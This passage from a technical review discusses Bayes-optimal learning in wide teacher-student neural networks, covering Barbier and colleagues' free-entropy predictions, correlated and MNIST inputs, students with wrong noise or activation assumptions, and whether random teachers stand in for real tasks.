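Barbier and colleagues report that the predicted free entropy is always within about 1 per cent of the correct value. Because the free entropy is nearly flat as a function of the overlap, a small numerical error can move its maximum from zero to a positive overlap. The matrix integrals are also hard to evaluate accurately when $k/d$ is small. Barbier and colleagues leave open whether the formula is exact, since numerical error may explain the whole discrepancy. The cruder version predicts this case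 correctly because its unspecialised solution always has the higher free entropy.

A second mismatch appears for an activation with quadratic and cubic parts, at $k=d/2$, $n=d^2$ and $\Delta=0.1$. Long Monte Carlo runs started from random weights settled at a value of $R_2$ about 1 per cent away from the prediction. Barbier and colleagues do not know whether this is a finite-size effect. They suggest refining the theory by tracking separately the parts of $S$ that come from units with different readout weights. But the mismatch also occurs when all the readout weights are equal, where the refinement would change nothing.

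### Correlated and real inputs

All of these wide-network results assume inputs with independent Gaussian coordinates. For Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, we can write $x=\Sigma^{1/2}\tilde x$, where $\tilde x$ is a standard Gaussian vector, and move the factor $\Sigma^{1/2}$ into the hidden weights. Different units still have independent weight vectors, but the entries within a vector are now correlated. If $\mu_2=0$, only the function $\psi$ changes. For Gaussian weights it becomes

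$$\psi(\hat q)=\frac12\int\big[\hat qs-\ln(1+\hat qs)\big]\,\rho(s)\,ds,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$.

This formula shows why correlations help the student. Suppose half of the eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1, so the average input variance is still 1. For a measurement strength of $\hat q=1$, the overlap $q=2\psi'(\hat q)$ is 0.63, compared with 0.5 for uncorrelated inputs. The student can predict well even with poor estimates of the weights in low-variance directions, because those weights hardly affect the output. In tests with $\tanh(2z)$ networks, $d=150$ and $k=75$, Barbier and colleagues likewise found a lower optimal error for more strongly correlated inputs.

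Real inputs are not Gaussian, so they also trained on MNIST images. They averaged blocks of pixels to reduce each image to $12\times12$, so $d=144$, and rescaled the images to mean zero and average variance 1. The 60,000 training images allow $n$ up to about $2.9\,d^2$. The labels came from a random teacher with $\tanh(2z)$ units, $k=d/2$ and $\Delta=0.1$. The Bayes-optimal error was close to the prediction for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, except at small $n/d^2$. A second test, with inputs from one layer of a random network, also supported replacing the inputs with Gaussian ones.

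The authors attribute the deviation for MNIST to a few eigenvalues of the covariance matrix that are much larger than the rest. The theory depends only on the density of eigenvalues, which a few outliers do not change in the limit of large $d$. At $d=144$, however, they can still account for a substantial part of the input variance. The experiment tests whether the theory works for realistic inputs, not digit recognition, since the labels come from a random teacher and are unrelated to the digits shown.

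The case of correlated inputs is unsolved for ReLU and other activations with a quadratic part. The student would have to recover the matrix $\Sigma^{1/2}S\,\Sigma^{1/2}$ from noisy measurements. GAMP-RIE corrects only the eigenvalues, which is no longer optimal because correlated inputs single out some directions. An optimal estimator must also correct the eigenvectors, and no tractable formula exists for that.

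### Students with wrong assumptions

If the student assumes the wrong prior or noise level, the teacher is no longer a typical sample from the student's posterior. The Nishimori identity then fails, and the proof that the posterior mean is optimal no longer applies.

A linear teacher illustrates the effect of assuming the wrong noise level. Let $n=2d$ and let the true noise variance be 0.1. A student that assumes noise variance $\tau$ performs ridge regression with penalty $\tau$, and the earlier formula gives its error. The student estimates its own error by its posterior variance $\tau m(\tau)$, where $m$ is the function in that formula.

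| Assumed noise variance | Error the student expects | Actual error of its posterior mean | Actual error of one posterior sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.106 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.169 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.228 | 0.642 |

Assuming too little noise barely harms the prediction here, but makes the student about ten times too confident. The error of one sample is also no longer twice that of the posterior mean. The ratio is 1.1 in the first row and 2.8 in the last. In the last row, the inner product of two posterior samples, divided by $d$, is 0.40, while that of a sample and the teacher is 0.59, so comparing two samples no longer shows how close they are to the teacher.

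In this example the posterior is still Gaussian, with a single peak, so replica symmetry still holds. This is not guaranteed with nonlinear hidden units. The posterior of a mismatched student may split into many regions, which would make the replica-symmetric formulas wrong. It can also have new kinds of solutions, such as the memorising ones in narrow networks. Barbier and colleagues expect their method to extend, without major changes, to networks that minimise the training error, if the teacher is still fully connected but has a different architecture. They have not yet done this.

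If the student has the wrong activation function, some error can remain however much data it is trained on. A student whose activation has only constant, linear and quadratic parts always outputs a quadratic function of the input. When the teacher uses ReLU, this student's error cannot fall below about 0.011, the variance of the teacher's parts above quadratic order, even if the student is much wider.

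A trained student can generalize better when its width differs from the teacher's. Nguyen and Barbier used a teacher with activation $\tanh(2z)$, $d=200$, $k=100$, $\Delta=0.01$ and readout weights proportional to $1/i$ for unit $i$. They trained students of different widths with ADAM. With $n=2kd$, or 40,000 examples, some narrower students had a lower test error than a student of the teacher's width.

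The reason is that the weakest units matter little and are hard to learn. Here, the first 20 units account for about 98 per cent of the sum of squared readout weights. Nguyen and Barbier calculate how many units a student can recover from a given dataset, and a student of about that width comes close to the optimal error. A wider student fits its extra units to noise. The posterior mean at full width avoids this because it averages over the weights that the data leave undetermined. A narrow student therefore has an advantage when a single network is trained, which is consistent with the posterior mean being optimal.

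### Random teachers and real tasks

Nobody expects the rule behind a real dataset to be a network with independent random weights. Barbier and colleagues acknowledge that the setting may look artificial, but they argue that neural networks can approximate very general classes of functions, so studying how students learn them gives widely applicable insights.

This reply justifies using networks as teachers, but not drawing their weights at random. Universal approximation means that some choice of weights approximates a given function. The theory gives the average error over weights drawn from the prior, and the weights that represent a useful function may be very unlike typical draws from it. For example, a linear function of the input accounts for most of the output variance of a random ReLU teacher, and nothing suggests that the same is true of recognising objects in images. The sample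 sizes in the theory are therefore not estimates for real tasks. Its mechanisms, such as students recovering units with large readout weights first, are more likely to apply to them.

Teachers with unequal readout weights are more realistic than those with equal weights. Nguyen and Barbier let the readout weights fall off as a power law, as in the example above with weights proportional to $1/i$, and support this choice by citing the power laws in the spectra of natural images and in word frequencies. They concede that these examples do not directly measure the importance of features, and that their model leaves out interactions between features.

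The results also describe trained networks, and Barbier and colleagues write that they make no theoretical claims about how learning proceeds during training. They find that a deep student recovers the teacher's first layer before its second as the number of examples increases, which means only that the first layer needs fewer examples. Each point on a learning curve represents a separate student with its own dataset and, in principle, unlimited computing time. Nguyen and Barbier note that gradient descent also learns features one after another during training, in an order similar to the one in which they become learnable as the dataset grows, but the theory of the posterior does not imply this. The equations predict the heights of many Monte Carlo and ADAM plateaus, but only experiments show how long the plateaus last.
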